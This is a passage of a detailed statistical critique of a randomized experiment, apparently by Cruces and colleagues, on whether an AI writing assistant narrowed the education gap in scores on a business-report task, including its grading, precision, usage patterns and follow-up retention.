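Such a bonus would affect the average gain far more than the narrowing of the gap. In the treatment group, including those who ignored the assistant, 57 percent of the less educated participants and 52 percent of the more educated submitted a fully copied reply. A bonus of half a standard deviation (SD) for each of these replies would inflate the two groups' average scores by about 0.29 and 0.26 SD. This would exaggerate the 0.408 SD narrowing by less than 0.03 SD. Giving the same bonus to suspected AI users in the control group, who were slightly more common among the more educated, would add about 0.02 SD to that exaggeration.

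It is harder to rule out that GPT-5-mini penalized clumsy human writing. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two open models marked essays down for informal or non-native phrasing. If GPT-5-mini did the same, and if less educated people write more informally, it would have exaggerated the gap in the control group, and part of the gap that the assistant closed would have come from the grading. But the two open models' scores had correlations of only 0.32 and 0.34 with human graders' scores, so GPT-5-mini seems to be a much better grader than either. The gap also narrowed about as much in content as in writing, although a grader that marks down someone's style might undervalue their ideas as well.

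The 117 replies with human grades are too few to estimate the narrowing precisely from those grades alone. The standard error of the narrowing is 0.122 SD with all 1,174 replies and would be about 0.39 SD with a tenth as many. Even if the students' grades produced exactly the same narrowing, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.35 to 1.16 SD, which includes zero.

The same 117 replies could be used to check whether GPT-5-mini's grading favors any of the four groups. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) recommends using a small set of human grades to estimate an AI grader's systematic errors and correct for them. Here, the researchers could subtract the students' average grade from GPT-5-mini's grade for each reply, which would cancel out most of the variation in quality between replies, and then compare these differences across the groups. Judging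 from the reported correlation, this would measure any bonus GPT-5-mini gives the treatment group to within roughly 0.13 SD, and any distortion in the measured narrowing of the education gap to within roughly 0.26 SD. Cruces and colleagues report the agreement between GPT-5-mini and the students only for all 117 replies together.

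## How much of the education gap closed

The participants fell into four groups, based on their education and whether they had access to the assistant. The table gives each group's average task score in standard deviations (SD), and comparing these averages shows how much the education gap closed. Some figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant | Effect of access |
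|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-education group | 0 | 1.242 | 1.242 |
| Higher-education group | 0.548 | 1.382 | 0.834 |
| Education gap | 0.548 | 0.139 | −0.408 |

Access to the assistant raised the average score by 1.242 SD in the lower-education group and by 0.834 SD in the higher-education group. The difference between these gains, 0.408 SD, is the amount by which the gap shrank:

share of the gap closed = 0.408 / 0.548 ≈ 0.75

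These are large gains. If scores followed a bell curve, the average lower-education participant with the assistant would have beaten about 89 percent of the lower-education participants without it. The lower-education group with the assistant also scored 0.694 SD higher than the higher-education group without it (1.242 versus 0.548). Cruces and colleagues point out that the first average is more than twice the second, but that ratio means little because zero on this scale is the average of the lower-education control group, not the score of a worthless reply. The 75 percent figure doesn't have this problem, since it compares two differences and would be the same in ordinary grade points.

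### The regression

The researchers estimated these differences with a regression, a formula that relates each person's score to a few characteristics:

score = β0 + β1 × H + β2 × A + β3 × (H × A) + u

H is 1 for people in the higher-education group and 0 for everyone else. A is 1 for people with access to the assistant and 0 for everyone else. The last term, u, covers whatever else made a person's score differ from their group's average, such as patience or a good night's sleep.

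| Coefficient | Estimate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| β0 | 0 | Average score of the lower-education group without the assistant |
| β1 | 0.548 | Education gap without the assistant |
| β2 | 1.242 | Effect of access in the lower-education group |
| β3 | −0.408 | Effect of access in the higher-education group minus the effect in the lower-education group |

The product H × A is called the interaction term, and it equals 1 only for higher-education participants with the assistant. Without this term, the formula would give the assistant the same effect in both education groups, and the predicted average for higher-education participants with the assistant would be 0.548 + 1.242 = 1.790. Their actual average was 1.382, so β3 is 1.382 − 1.790 = −0.408. A β3 of zero would have left the gap unchanged, a positive value would have widened it, and −0.548 would have closed it completely.

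The regression adds no assumptions about how education and AI combine, because its four coefficients exactly reproduce the four group averages. Its main use is to provide standard errors, which allow for scores varying more in some groups than in others.

The test of β3 is a direct test of whether the gap changed. The gap was significant without the assistant and not significant with it, but this alone doesn't show that the gap narrowed. Two gaps of 0.20 and 0.14 SD, each with a standard error of 0.087, would also fall on either side of the usual 5 percent threshold, even though they are nearly the same size. The team also announced the β3 comparison in advance. The abstract of the registry entry, *Does large language model technology really equalize low- and high-skill workers?*, describes a study of how the effect of AI help differs between high- and low-skilled people.

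### How precise is the 75 percent?

The gap narrowed by 0.408 SD, with a standard error of 0.122. That is about twice the standard error of any one group's average, because the narrowing combines four averages, each with its own sampling error. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.65 SD, so the gap almost certainly shrank, but the size of the change is much less certain.

The p-value for the narrowing is a little under 0.001. The team's main results cover six outcomes, which makes it more likely that at least one is significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction, a strict way to allow for this, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. That would give about 0.005, which is still significant at the 1 percent level. The team doesn't apply this correction because it treats the overall task score as the main outcome and the others as parts or consequences of it.

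The gap that remained among people with the assistant, 0.139 SD, is harder to interpret because its standard error of 0.087 makes it compatible with both no gap and a gap of about 0.31 SD. If the true gap were exactly 0.139 SD, an experiment of this size would produce a significant result at the 5 percent level only about 36 percent of the time. Raising that chance to 80 percent would have required around 1,700 people with the assistant instead of 562.

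Cruces and colleagues call the remaining gap "large and economically meaningful", but "large" seems too strong. If scores follow a bell curve, the average higher-education participant with the assistant would score higher than about 55 percent of the lower-education participants with the assistant, compared with 71 percent when neither group had it. The researchers also take the remaining gap as a sign that human capital still matters when people have AI. That may well be true, but the task scores alone can't establish it, since they are compatible with no gap at all.

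In the abstract, Cruces and colleagues give the share closed as three-quarters, without a margin of error. The calculation below is not theirs, but it uses their standard errors. It relies on the delta method, a standard approximation for the uncertainty of a ratio. Let R be the share of the gap that remained:

R = 0.139 / 0.548 ≈ 0.254

standard error of R ≈ √(0.087² + 0.254² × 0.086²) / 0.548 ≈ 0.16

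The two gaps are estimated from different people, so their errors are independent and the formula can add their squares. A range of about two standard errors on either side of the estimate gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 43 to 107 percent for the share of the gap closed. A share above 100 percent would mean that the lower-education group had overtaken the higher-education group.

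The delta method can mislead when a ratio's denominator is uncertain. Fieller's method allows for this and gives a similar range of about 38 to 106 percent. It is safer to say that the assistant closed at least a third of the gap, and probably much more, than to treat three-quarters as a precise figure. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the estimated gap among participants who had the assistant, so a larger treatment group would have reduced it more than a larger control group.

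The estimates changed little when the researchers removed 25 very poor replies, or when they counted only people with a finished degree as having higher education.

### Content, writing and the root cause

The separate grades for content and writing show that the assistant did more to narrow the gap than fix people's spelling and paragraphs. Those fixes alone could have narrowed it, since chatbots write fluent prose.

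| Outcome | Gain, lower-education | Gain, higher-education | Gap without the assistant | Gap with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 1.166 SD | 0.777 SD | 0.525 SD | 0.136 SD |
| Writing | 1.201 SD | 0.820 SD | 0.503 SD | 0.122 SD |
| Found the root cause | 34.6 points | 23.4 points | 15.2 points | 4.0 points |

The assistant narrowed the gap by 0.389 SD in content and 0.382 SD in writing, about three quarters of the original gap in each case. Both changes are significant at the 1 percent level. The remaining gaps are not statistically significant (p = 0.122 for content and 0.127 for writing). The same grader scored content and writing on the same replies, so the two results are not independent.

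The last row of the table shows the change in the percentage of people who found the root cause, such as the inexperienced grill staff in the burger task. Without the assistant, 49.5 percent of the lower-education group and 64.7 percent of the higher-education group found it. With the assistant, 84.1 and 88.1 percent did. The gap narrowed by 11.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.8. This is significant at the 5 percent level, but would not be after the Bonferroni correction.

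The assistant reduced failures by about the same proportion in both groups. The share of people who missed the root cause fell from 50.5 to 15.9 percent in the lower-education group, a 69 percent reduction, and from 35.3 to 11.9 percent in the higher-education group, a 66 percent reduction. The gap narrowed mainly because the less educated had more failures to eliminate.

Both descriptions are correct, but they support different claims. A manager who counts wrong diagnoses would see the two groups become much more alike. The root-cause results, however, offer little evidence that AI is especially helpful to less educated people.

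### Time, and what "productivity" means here

The groups converged on every task outcome except completion time. The researchers measured completion time in minutes and recorded anything over 20 minutes as 20.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-education group | 10.70 min | 9.74 min | −0.96 min |
| Higher-education group | 10.42 min | 8.91 min | −1.51 min |

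Without the assistant, the two groups took almost the same time. With it, the lower-education group finished about 9 percent faster (significant only at the 10 percent level) and the higher-education group about 15 percent faster (significant at the 1 percent level). The more educated participants' lead therefore grew from 0.27 to 0.83 minutes, but this increase of 0.55 minutes has a standard error of 0.71 and could easily be due to chance. These results give no sign that the groups converged in speed, and only a hint that they diverged.

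The paper's "productivity gap", a term Lichtinger also uses for it, is a gap in the quality of one answer, whereas productivity usually means output per unit of input, such as per hour of work. Two equally good replies get the same task score even if one took 5 minutes and the other took 15.

Dividing the task score by time wouldn't make sense, because a score of zero doesn't mean zero output. But it is possible to make a rough calculation with the share of people who found the root cause. If people did tasks like this one after another, at the average speeds and success rates in the experiment, their correct diagnoses per hour would be:

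| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-education group | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Higher-education group | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| Difference | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Before rounding, the difference falls by about a fifth, from 0.95 to 0.75. The higher-education group's lead in percentage terms falls much more, from 34 to 14 percent. The calculation ignores the quality of the proposed solutions and treats the difference in speed as real, though it might be due to chance. Still, it suggests that the three-quarters figure would not apply unchanged in a workplace that measured output per hour.

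The assistant also made the task feel easier by about the same amount in both groups, even though the less educated participants gained more in quality. People with access were about 7 percentage points more likely to call the task "easy" or "very easy", an effect significant at the 10 percent level. Among those with the assistant, the more educated still found the task easier than the less educated did.

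### From access to use

The gains reported so far are effects of access to AI. Access raised the share of people using AI by 70 percentage points in the lower-education group and 71 in the higher-education group. If access improved scores only through AI use, the effect of using AI must be larger than the effect of access.

Imagine 100 lower-education participants who are offered the assistant. The offer gets 70 of them to use AI, and the other 30 do what they would have done without it. If the offer makes no difference to the scores of those 30, the whole group's improvement must come from the 70. The average effect on them is therefore the effect of access divided by the increase in use:

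lower-education group: 1.242 / 0.70 ≈ 1.77 SD

higher-education group: 0.834 / 0.71 ≈ 1.17 SD

Economists call this an instrumental-variables estimate. Cruces and colleagues mention the method and say it wouldn't change their qualitative conclusions, but they focus on access. The two figures here are rough calculations from their results.

The key assumption is that assignment to the treatment group affected scores only by getting people to use AI. The tutorial could violate this if, for instance, practising with a map taught someone who never opened the chat window during the task to read the boss's questions more carefully. The method also requires that nobody who would otherwise have used AI avoided it because of the offer, which seems a safe assumption.

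The estimates also depend on how many people in the control group secretly used a chatbot. If the true share were 20 percent in both education groups, instead of the estimated 11 and 15 percent, the effects of use would rise but would still be larger for the lower-education group, at about 2.0 SD compared with 1.3 SD for the higher-education group.

The two effects of use differ by 0.60 SD, slightly more than the original gap of 0.548 SD. The original gap is for all participants, but the effects of use apply only to those whose use of AI depended on the offer, so comparing the two doesn't establish whether the gap would disappear if everyone used the assistant. The experiment doesn't show how far apart those people would have scored without AI, or how much the assistant would have helped the people who chose not to use it.

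### Did the top of the scale cause the narrowing?

A ceiling effect could have exaggerated the narrowing in Argentina, since grades couldn't go above 10 and the higher-education group started closer to the top. Suppose one participant would have earned a 5 without the assistant and another an 8, and the assistant made both replies good enough to deserve more than 10. Both would get a 10, and the data would show no gap between them even if one reply was much better.

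Cruces and colleagues reply that if the assistant had made the task too easy, many more people would have scored near the top of the scale. Among those who had the assistant, only about 13 percent of the lower-education group and 21 percent of the higher-education group scored 9.75 or more.

In the treatment group, 21 percent of the higher-education group's replies got the top score, compared with 13 percent of the lower-education group's. The ceiling could therefore have lowered the more educated group's average more, as the objection requires, but it would have had to lower it by a lot. If every top-scoring reply deserved the same number of extra points, the gap between the groups would grow by only 8 percent of that number. To cancel a narrowing of 0.408 SD, each of these replies would have to be about 5 SD better than its grade. Even if only the higher-education group's top replies deserved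 extra points, each would need almost 2 SD.

The spread of scores also shows little sign of a hard ceiling, which would have squeezed a group's scores together. Based on the standard errors and group sizes, the standard deviation in the higher-education group was about 1.12 without the assistant and 1.05 with it. In the lower-education group, it went from 1.00 to about 1.02.

These checks are less effective at ruling out ceilings on individual items. Each item has a maximum score, so someone who already gets most of the content points can gain only a few more, even if their total is well below 10. In the root-cause results, for example, a group in which 65 percent already succeed can gain at most 35 percentage points, while a group in which 50 percent succeed can gain up to 50.

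The Elo ratings rank replies against each other and have no upper limit, so an outstanding reply can score well above a good one even if both would get nearly full marks on the original 0 to 10 scale. The gap still narrowed significantly with these ratings, and the authors describe the results as similar in size to the main ones. The limits of the 0 to 10 scale are therefore unlikely to have produced the narrowing.

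However, Elo ratings can't remove the limit the task puts on how good an answer can be. Each report has one root cause, and once someone has found it, explained it clearly and proposed a sensible remedy, there is little left to improve. On a more open-ended problem, the most capable people might have added more to what the assistant gave them, and the gap might have closed less.

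## How the two groups used the assistant

The software saved every message in the chat window. Cruces and colleagues used these records to investigate why the assistant closed most of the education gap and why some of it may have remained. They analysed the conversations of the 471 people in the treatment group who used the assistant during the task, 198 from the lower-education group and 273 from the higher-education group.

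### Tagging the conversations

The researchers used a language model to tag each conversation. Some tags describe how people worked through the problem, some describe how they got the reply written, and some describe how they managed the conversation.

The simplest measure of working through the problem is the share of the task on which a participant asked for help. Each part of the task has the same weight as in the content grade, so a participant who asked only whether the delivery platform was to blame (20 percent) and what the business should do (40 percent) would score 60 percent.

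An index of reasoning instructions measures how well people guided the assistant's analysis. It rises when someone asks for evidence from the data, asks the assistant to check one source against another or compare several solutions, or supplies information the assistant lacked, above all the boss's email. The index gives less weight to behaviors that tend to occur together, so that near-duplicates don't count twice. It is scaled so that lower-education users have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

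For the writing, the model recorded whether people asked the assistant to draft the reply, extend their own draft or edit it, and how detailed their instructions were. It also recorded how much AI text the final reply contained. A "full copy" contains only AI text, although the participant may have combined it from several messages.

Three tags describe the conversation itself:

- A specific first message is longer than one sentence and either gives context or directs the assistant to the data.
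- An iterative conversation has more than two messages from the user, with later ones asking for additions or improvements.
- A structured conversation has at least two messages that develop the task, for example by raising a new question. Asking for a shorter version doesn't count.

A structured conversation isn't necessarily a better one. If someone pastes the boss's whole email into the first message, gets a good answer and submits it, the conversation counts as unstructured by this definition.

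Cruces and colleagues checked the grades against those of human graders but report no such check for the tags. Random tagging errors would make real differences between the education groups look smaller, but the differences would look larger if the model tagged polished writing as detailed instructions.

### Similar amounts of help

| | Lower-education users | Higher-education users |
|---|---|---|
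| Messages sent | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Characters sent | 794 | 847 |
| Share of the task on which they sought help | 60.8% | 61.5% |
| Asked the assistant to draft the reply | 70.2% | 65.2% |
| Reasoning instructions (index) | 0 | 0.174 SD |
| Drafting instructions (index) | 0 | 0.066 SD |
| Specific first message | 28.8% | 35.5% |
| Iterative conversation | 46.5% | 47.3% |
| Structured conversation | 14.1% | 21.6% |
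| Reply fully copied from the assistant | 70.2% | 60.1% |
| Reply partly copied | 24.2% | 30.8% |
| Reply paraphrased AI text | 4.5% | 7.3% |
| Reply used no AI text | 1.0% | 1.8% |

The two groups sent about the same number of messages and sought help with about the same share of the task. They also rated the assistant's usefulness and their comfort with it similarly. The more educated users were more likely to hold a structured conversation and gave more detailed reasoning instructions, while the less educated users were more likely to submit a full copy.

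Only those three differences are statistically significant, and the one in reasoning instructions is significant only at the 10 percent level. Cruces and colleagues compared the groups on 16 measures, including a few that the table omits, so one or two differences could reach that level by chance. They say they are looking at sizes and patterns here, not running formal tests, and the evidence for two distinct styles of use is only suggestive.

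The team's earlier analysis split the index of reasoning instructions into its two parts. The groups differed by 0.183 SD in how much careful reasoning they asked for, but by only 0.033 SD in how much context they supplied. The less educated users were therefore about as good as the more educated users at telling the assistant what the boss wanted, which the tutorial had taught them to do.

### The authors' explanation

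Cruces and colleagues argue that the assistant relaxed constraints that hold less educated people back more than others. In the burger task, someone who finds the cause of the delay but can't write a clear email will lose points, and so will a good writer who misses the cause. The assistant can supply the structure, the analysis and the prose, so people who lack more of these have more to gain.

Cruces and colleagues attribute the remaining gap of 0.139 SD to differences in how people used the assistant. More educated participants steered it somewhat better and more often used its text as material for their own replies. Lombardi (2026) made the same two points for a general audience in *AI can equalize not eliminate fundamental abilities*, and said that when people mixed AI text with their own, the quality still seemed to reflect differences in education. Cruces and colleagues acknowledge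 that practice could also explain the better steering, since more of the higher-education group had used AI before.

The chats fit the explanation for the narrowing well. Among users, the share of the task on which people sought help explains 42 percent of the variation in task scores. Those who sought help with the whole task scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher on average than those who sought none. The two education groups sought help with almost the same share of the task, as one would expect if the less educated benefited from the assistant as much as the more educated.

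Some of this correlation is built in, because the measure uses the same weights as the content grade. If the assistant usually gives good answers, someone who asks about 60 percent of the task will tend to get about 60 percent of the points. The correlation may also reflect differences between participants, since they chose how to use the assistant. A conscientious person might both copy in every question and check the replies carefully. The experiment randomly assigned access to the assistant but not how much people used it, so it can't show that asking for more help caused higher scores.

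### Did better steering leave a gap?

The steering explanation is harder to support. The share of the task on which people sought help explains 42 percent of the variation in scores by itself. Adding the other measures of use, which cover how people wrote their instructions, organized the conversation and reused the text, raises that to only 49 percent.

It is possible to estimate how much the steering differences could matter by multiplying each one by its association with scores. The calculation is not the authors', but it uses their figures:

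reasoning instructions: 0.174 × 0.250 ≈ 0.04 SD

first message, iteration and structure: (0.067 × 0.577) + (0.008 × 0.289) + (0.075 × 0.311) ≈ 0.06 SD

These two figures overlap because a first message containing the boss's email raises both, so adding them would count some behaviour twice. At face value, either could account for a good part of the 0.139 SD gap, but both are probably too high. People who steer well presumably also ask about more of the task, so the associations with scores include the benefit of asking about more. That benefit can't have contributed to the gap, because the two education groups didn't differ in how much of the task they asked about.

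### Copying and blending

If more educated people did better because they blended the assistant's text with their own, blended replies should score higher than copied ones. They don't. The researchers compared each type of reply with replies that used no AI text:

| Type of reply | Approximate number of users | Score relative to replies with no AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 303 | 1.672 SD higher |
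| Partial copy | 132 | 1.560 SD higher |
| Paraphrase | 29 | 0.923 SD higher |
| No AI text | 7 | – |

The comparison with the last row is weak because it rests on about seven people. The comparison between full and partial copies is much stronger, and full copies scored about 0.11 SD higher. That difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't suggest that people improved the assistant's text by adding their own. Paraphrases scored considerably lower, although there were few of them.

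If each type of reply had received its average score regardless of who submitted it, these copying habits alone would have made the less educated group score about 0.04 SD higher than the more educated group.

Blending could still explain the remaining gap if it helped the more educated and hurt the less educated. Cruces and colleagues pooled the education groups in this analysis, so the two effects could have cancelled out. About a third of users partly copied or paraphrased the assistant's reply. For them to produce the whole remaining gap, the more educated among them would have to outscore the less educated by nearly 0.5 SD, which is close to the gap without AI. That is plausible if the sentences they wrote themselves determined their grades. But it would also mean that the less educated blenders would have scored higher by pasting in the reply unchanged.

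A language model graded the answers, and if it is biased towards AI text, it would overrate answers copied in full the most. People may also have started rewriting because the assistant's answer was poor, which would make blending look worse than it is.

### People who never opened the chat

The conversations can't account for people who didn't have one. The more educated were five percentage points more likely to use the assistant (86 percent, against 81). Multiplying that difference by the effect of use in each education group gives the gap it could produce by itself:

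0.05 × 1.17 ≈ 0.06 SD to 0.05 × 1.77 ≈ 0.09 SD

This estimate also does not come from the paper. It assumes that the people who ignored the assistant would have gained as much from it as those who used it, but they may have had good reason to ignore it. The difference in uptake could also be due to chance (p is about 0.14). Still, roughly half of the remaining gap might have nothing to do with steering or blending. An employer could perhaps close that part by getting everyone to open the chat window, which is much easier than teaching people to manage a conversation with an AI model.

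### More equal people, or the same machine's work?

Most users submitted replies written entirely by the assistant, which the rules allowed. This suggests a simpler explanation for the narrowing gap than the one about constraints. If two people submit work written by the same assistant, their grades will be similar whatever their education.

A crude calculation, again not from the paper, shows how far this account can go. Suppose that every reply containing pasted AI text got the same average score, *a*, in both education groups. Suppose also that everyone else in the treatment group, including those who ignored the assistant, scored like the control group with the same education. Pasted text appeared in the replies of about 77 percent of the less educated participants and 78 percent of the more educated. The shares are almost equal because the more educated used the assistant more often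 but pasted from it less often. The average scores would then be:

lower-education group: 0.77 × a + 0.23 × 0

higher-education group: 0.78 × a + 0.22 × 0.548

With *a* set to 1.6 SD, the results are very close to what happened:

| | Calculated | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-education group | 1.23 | 1.242 |
| Higher-education group | 1.37 | 1.382 |
| Gap | 0.14 | 0.139 |

The value of *a* was chosen to match the average scores, so the first two rows are as expected. The gap is more informative because it stays between 0.13 and 0.15 SD for any value of *a* from 1 to 2. Nearly all of it comes from the roughly one-fifth of participants who pasted nothing, among whom the old education gap is assumed to persist. This calculation already includes the difference in uptake, so the earlier estimate of 0.06 to 0.09 SD shouldn't be added to it.

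The match doesn't prove that the account is right. The remaining gap is measured so imprecisely that many other accounts would fit it too, and participants who paraphrased the assistant surely got some benefit from it. But the calculation reproduces the results while giving the more educated no advantage in using AI. A direct test would be to compare the scores of fully copied replies between the two education groups. If the more educated were better at steering the assistant, their copied replies should score higher. Cruces and colleagues don't report this comparison.

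The assistant's output depended on which questions participants passed on, so calling it "the same machine's work" is also a little unfair to them. On average, users sought help with only about 61 percent of the task. Someone who copied in the whole email could have had help with all of it, so the most valuable skill in using this assistant may have been passing on the question in full.

### The missing comparison

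The paper doesn't report how the assistant scores when working alone, which would affect how we interpret the experiment. To measure this, the researchers could give GPT-4.1 the report and the boss's email, ask for a reply, repeat this many times for each version of the task, and grade the replies in the usual way.

If the assistant alone averaged 1.6 SD, about the same as *a* in the calculation above, people who pasted its text would have added nothing on average beyond passing on the request. If it averaged only 1 SD, they would have improved on it, and it would make sense to ask whether the more educated improved on it more. If it averaged 2.2 SD, they would have done worse than the assistant alone, by leaving out questions or rewriting good answers, and the remaining gap might show which group lost more.

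Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave professionals 20- to 30-minute writing tasks and had experienced people in the same occupations grade the results. Of the participants with access to ChatGPT, 68 percent said they had submitted its first output unedited. On average, participants were active for three minutes after pasting in a large block of text, and those who stayed active longer got no better grades. The ChatGPT group's grades were no higher than those of raw ChatGPT output, even when a top grade earned a bonus. Noy and Zhang concluded that ChatGPT was mainly replacing effort, not complementing skill.

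With stronger models, people may even make the work worse. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to use one of 13 models or no AI. On self-contained analysis and writing tasks, the closest to the Argentine task, expert graders gave people without AI an average of 3.52 out of 7 and people with AI about 4.35, whichever model they had. The weakest models alone scored around 3.3 to 3.7, so people improved on their drafts. The best models alone scored above 6, but people with access to them still averaged about 4.35.

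Merali describes human intervention in the strongest models' work as destructive. People with AI may also have scored lower than the AI alone partly because some of them made little use of it. Participants rated their own use at 3.59 out of 5. In either case, detecting the loss required a score for the AI alone. In Argentina, both education groups could have had a similar loss, and the gap between their scores wouldn't show it.

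## What remained when the assistant was removed

Most people who used the assistant sent the boss text that it had written, so their grades don't show whether they understood what they sent. Cruces and colleagues checked this with a short follow-up right after the task, in which nobody had the assistant.

### Explaining the problem to the boss

In the follow-up for the burger version, participants imagine that a week has passed since they sent the email. Ramiro has been ill and hasn't read it. Ramiro is about to go into a meeting about the problem and asks for a brief explanation of the North branch's low ratings. Participants actually answered straight after submitting their reply.

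Participants then answered two multiple-choice questions. In the first, they identified what the graph had shown about orders at the two branches. In the second, they chose the correct statement about the staff from four options. The correct one was that both branches had the same number of grill workers, which someone could remember without having realized why the grill workers mattered.

The open question counts for half of the follow-up score, and each multiple-choice question for a quarter. The prize depended partly on these answers, so participants had a reason to try. As with the task, the unit is the standard deviation (SD) in the lower-education control group, but it is calculated from follow-up scores, so a gain of 0.1 SD here is not the same amount as 0.1 SD on the task.

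| | Whole follow-up | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of access, lower-education group | 0.171 | 0.237 | −0.078 |
| Effect of access, higher-education group | 0.071 | 0.118 | −0.075 |
| Education gap, control group | 0.300 | 0.260 | 0.208 |
| Education gap, treatment group | 0.200 | 0.141 | 0.211 |

Having the assistant during the task raised the lower-education group's follow-up score by 0.171 SD. This gain is barely significant at the 5 percent level and would not remain significant after a correction for the six main outcomes. The higher-education group's gain of 0.071 SD is not significant. Both gains come from the open question, where the lower-education group's improvement is significant at the 1 percent level. On the multiple-choice questions, people who had used the assistant did slightly worse in both groups, but the differences could easily be due to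 chance.

The difference between the two kinds of question makes sense. The assistant's answers often included the root cause, which the boss wanted to know. But people who used the assistant to read the graph had less reason to study the graph themselves.

The two groups' gains in the overall follow-up score differ by 0.100 SD, with a standard error of 0.118 (p = 0.398). This difference is not statistically significant, so the results don't show that only the less educated retained a benefit. On the open question, the average gain across the two groups, weighted by size, is about 0.17 SD, with a standard error of about 0.06. That is reasonable evidence that some of the benefit carried over for participants in general.

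Cruces and colleagues take these results as evidence against pure delegation. If people had simply passed the work to the assistant, they should have known less about the problem than the control group, who had to study the report themselves. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect on the follow-up score runs from about 0 to 0.34 SD in the lower-education group and from about −0.09 to 0.23 SD in the higher-education group, so a large average loss is unlikely. Some people may still have pasted the assistant's answer unread, with their lower scores offset in the average by those who read it carefully.

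### How much carried over

The task and follow-up scores measure different things, so the much smaller gains on the follow-up are not directly comparable with those on the task. A fairer comparison uses only the root cause, which participants had to explain both times. On the task, access to the assistant raised the share of lower-education participants who found the root cause by 34.6 percentage points, or about 0.72 SD on that measure. On the open question a few minutes later, the gain was 0.237 SD, about a third as large. In the higher-education group, the gain on the open question was about a quarter of the gain on the task.

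This rough calculation is not from the paper. The open question allowed partial credit, and some people may have answered hastily and left out things they knew. Still, it seems that many participants sent the boss a correct diagnosis that they couldn't, or at least didn't, repeat minutes later.

The education gap in the follow-up was 0.300 SD in the control group and 0.200 SD in the treatment group. These estimates imply that a third of the gap closed, compared with three quarters on the task. But the confidence interval for the change runs from a narrowing of about 0.33 SD, enough to close the gap completely, to a widening of about 0.13 SD.

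In their abstract, Cruces and colleagues write that a sizable education gap "re-emerges" in the follow-up. The gap within the treatment group grew only slightly, from 0.139 SD on the task to 0.200 SD in the follow-up. The assistant's contribution is clearer when the lower-education treatment group is compared with the higher-education control group. The lower-education group was ahead by 0.694 SD on the task, when it had the assistant, and behind by 0.129 SD in the follow-up, although the follow-up difference isn't significant (p = 0.131).

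### Time spent and help sought

To find out who retained the most, the researchers split the treatment group at the median share of the task on which people had sought help, counting those who ignored the assistant as having sought none. They also split it at the median time spent on the task, which they treat as a measure of engagement. Each of the four combinations contains roughly a quarter of the treatment group.

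| | Task score | Follow-up score |
|---|---|---|
| Much help, more time | 1.878 SD | 0.732 SD |
| Much help, less time | 1.972 SD | 0.065 SD |
| Little help, more time | 0.926 SD | 0.490 SD |
| Little help, less time | 0.554 SD | −0.154 SD |

Among participants who sought a lot of help, those who worked slowly and those who worked quickly did about equally well on the task (p = 0.206). In the follow-up, the slower participants scored 0.667 SD higher, a difference significant at the 1 percent level. This held in both education groups. Participants could evidently get a good grade by asking the assistant about everything and submitting the result, but those who worked that way could explain much less of it afterwards.

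In the abstract, Cruces and colleagues put the lesson more strongly, saying that people did much better in the follow-up "only when intensive AI use is combined with sustained effort". The table doesn't really support "only". People who spent more time but sought little help scored 0.490 SD, far above those who worked quickly and sought a lot of help. Among people who sought little help, those who spent more time outscored those who worked quickly by 0.644 SD, nearly the same gap as among people who sought a lot. Seeking more help was associated with a further gain of about 0.2 SD in both the slower and quicker groups. Time and help each seem to add something, but the pooled figures show no sign that combining them adds anything extra.

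That similarity also raises doubt about what time spent measures. If slower people have the same advantage however much they used the assistant, the advantage may have little to do with AI. Cruces and colleagues could check this in the control group, where people also chose how long to spend. If slower control participants also outscored quicker ones by about 0.65 SD, the four-way split would mostly show that careful people do better on tests. They report the split only for the treatment group.

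The researchers did not assign anyone to work slowly or quickly, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. The pattern held after they adjusted for education group, age, gender, employment and work experience, and it looked similar when they divided people at the 33rd or 66th percentile. But none of those characteristics measures how well someone reads a table, how interested they were in the problem or how much they wanted the prize. Any of these could lead a person to spend longer on the task and answer the follow-up better.

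Hurry is perhaps the simplest alternative explanation. Someone who wants to finish a survey quickly will rush the task and probably the follow-up too. A rushed participant can still submit an excellent reply with the assistant's help, but a rushed explanation to Ramiro, written without it, gets a poor grade even if the participant knows the answer. To establish that effort itself made the difference, the researchers would have to randomize it, for example by requiring half of the treatment group to explain the diagnosis in their own words before submitting.

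### The same problem, minutes later

Because the follow-up posed no new problem, a participant who had read the assistant's reply once and remembered that the grill workers were inexperienced could get full marks on the open question without being any better at diagnosing business problems. The control group had seen no such reply, and half of its less educated members had missed the root cause. Some of the carry-over may therefore come from having seen the right answer, which a printed solution could also have provided.

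Cruces and colleagues chose the term "carry over" instead of "learning" because the questions came right after the task and did not require the same skills on a new one. They already had the materials for a harder test. People who had worked on the burger problem could have returned a week later to do the cafeteria version, which has the same structure, without AI. That could have shown whether people who had learned to look past a misleading total in one report would do so in another.

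The follow-up also cannot detect a slow loss of skill in reading reports, because participants used the assistant for only about ten minutes.

### A week later

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave students more time to forget what they had learned. They had 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in the United States, spend up to 35 minutes learning about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and writing an essay on the topic. Some students, chosen at random, were given a ChatGPT account and allowed to use any AI tool, while the others were forbidden to use AI. About 68 percent of those allowed to use AI did so. All the students then took a short test without AI or notes. About a week later, 204 of them came back for a longer test with different questions and an essay on a new prompt, again without AI.

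On the first test, students without access to AI answered 56.3 percent of the questions correctly, and access raised scores by 6.7 percentage points. A week later, the advantage was 5.1 points, about three quarters of the original gain. Each gain equals 0.27 SD on its own test. The later essays were also better in style (by 0.30 SD) and relevance (by 0.26 SD), but the improvement in overall quality was not significant.

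Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could account for up to a third of the gain on the first test. Students who had been allowed to use AI were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules on that test.

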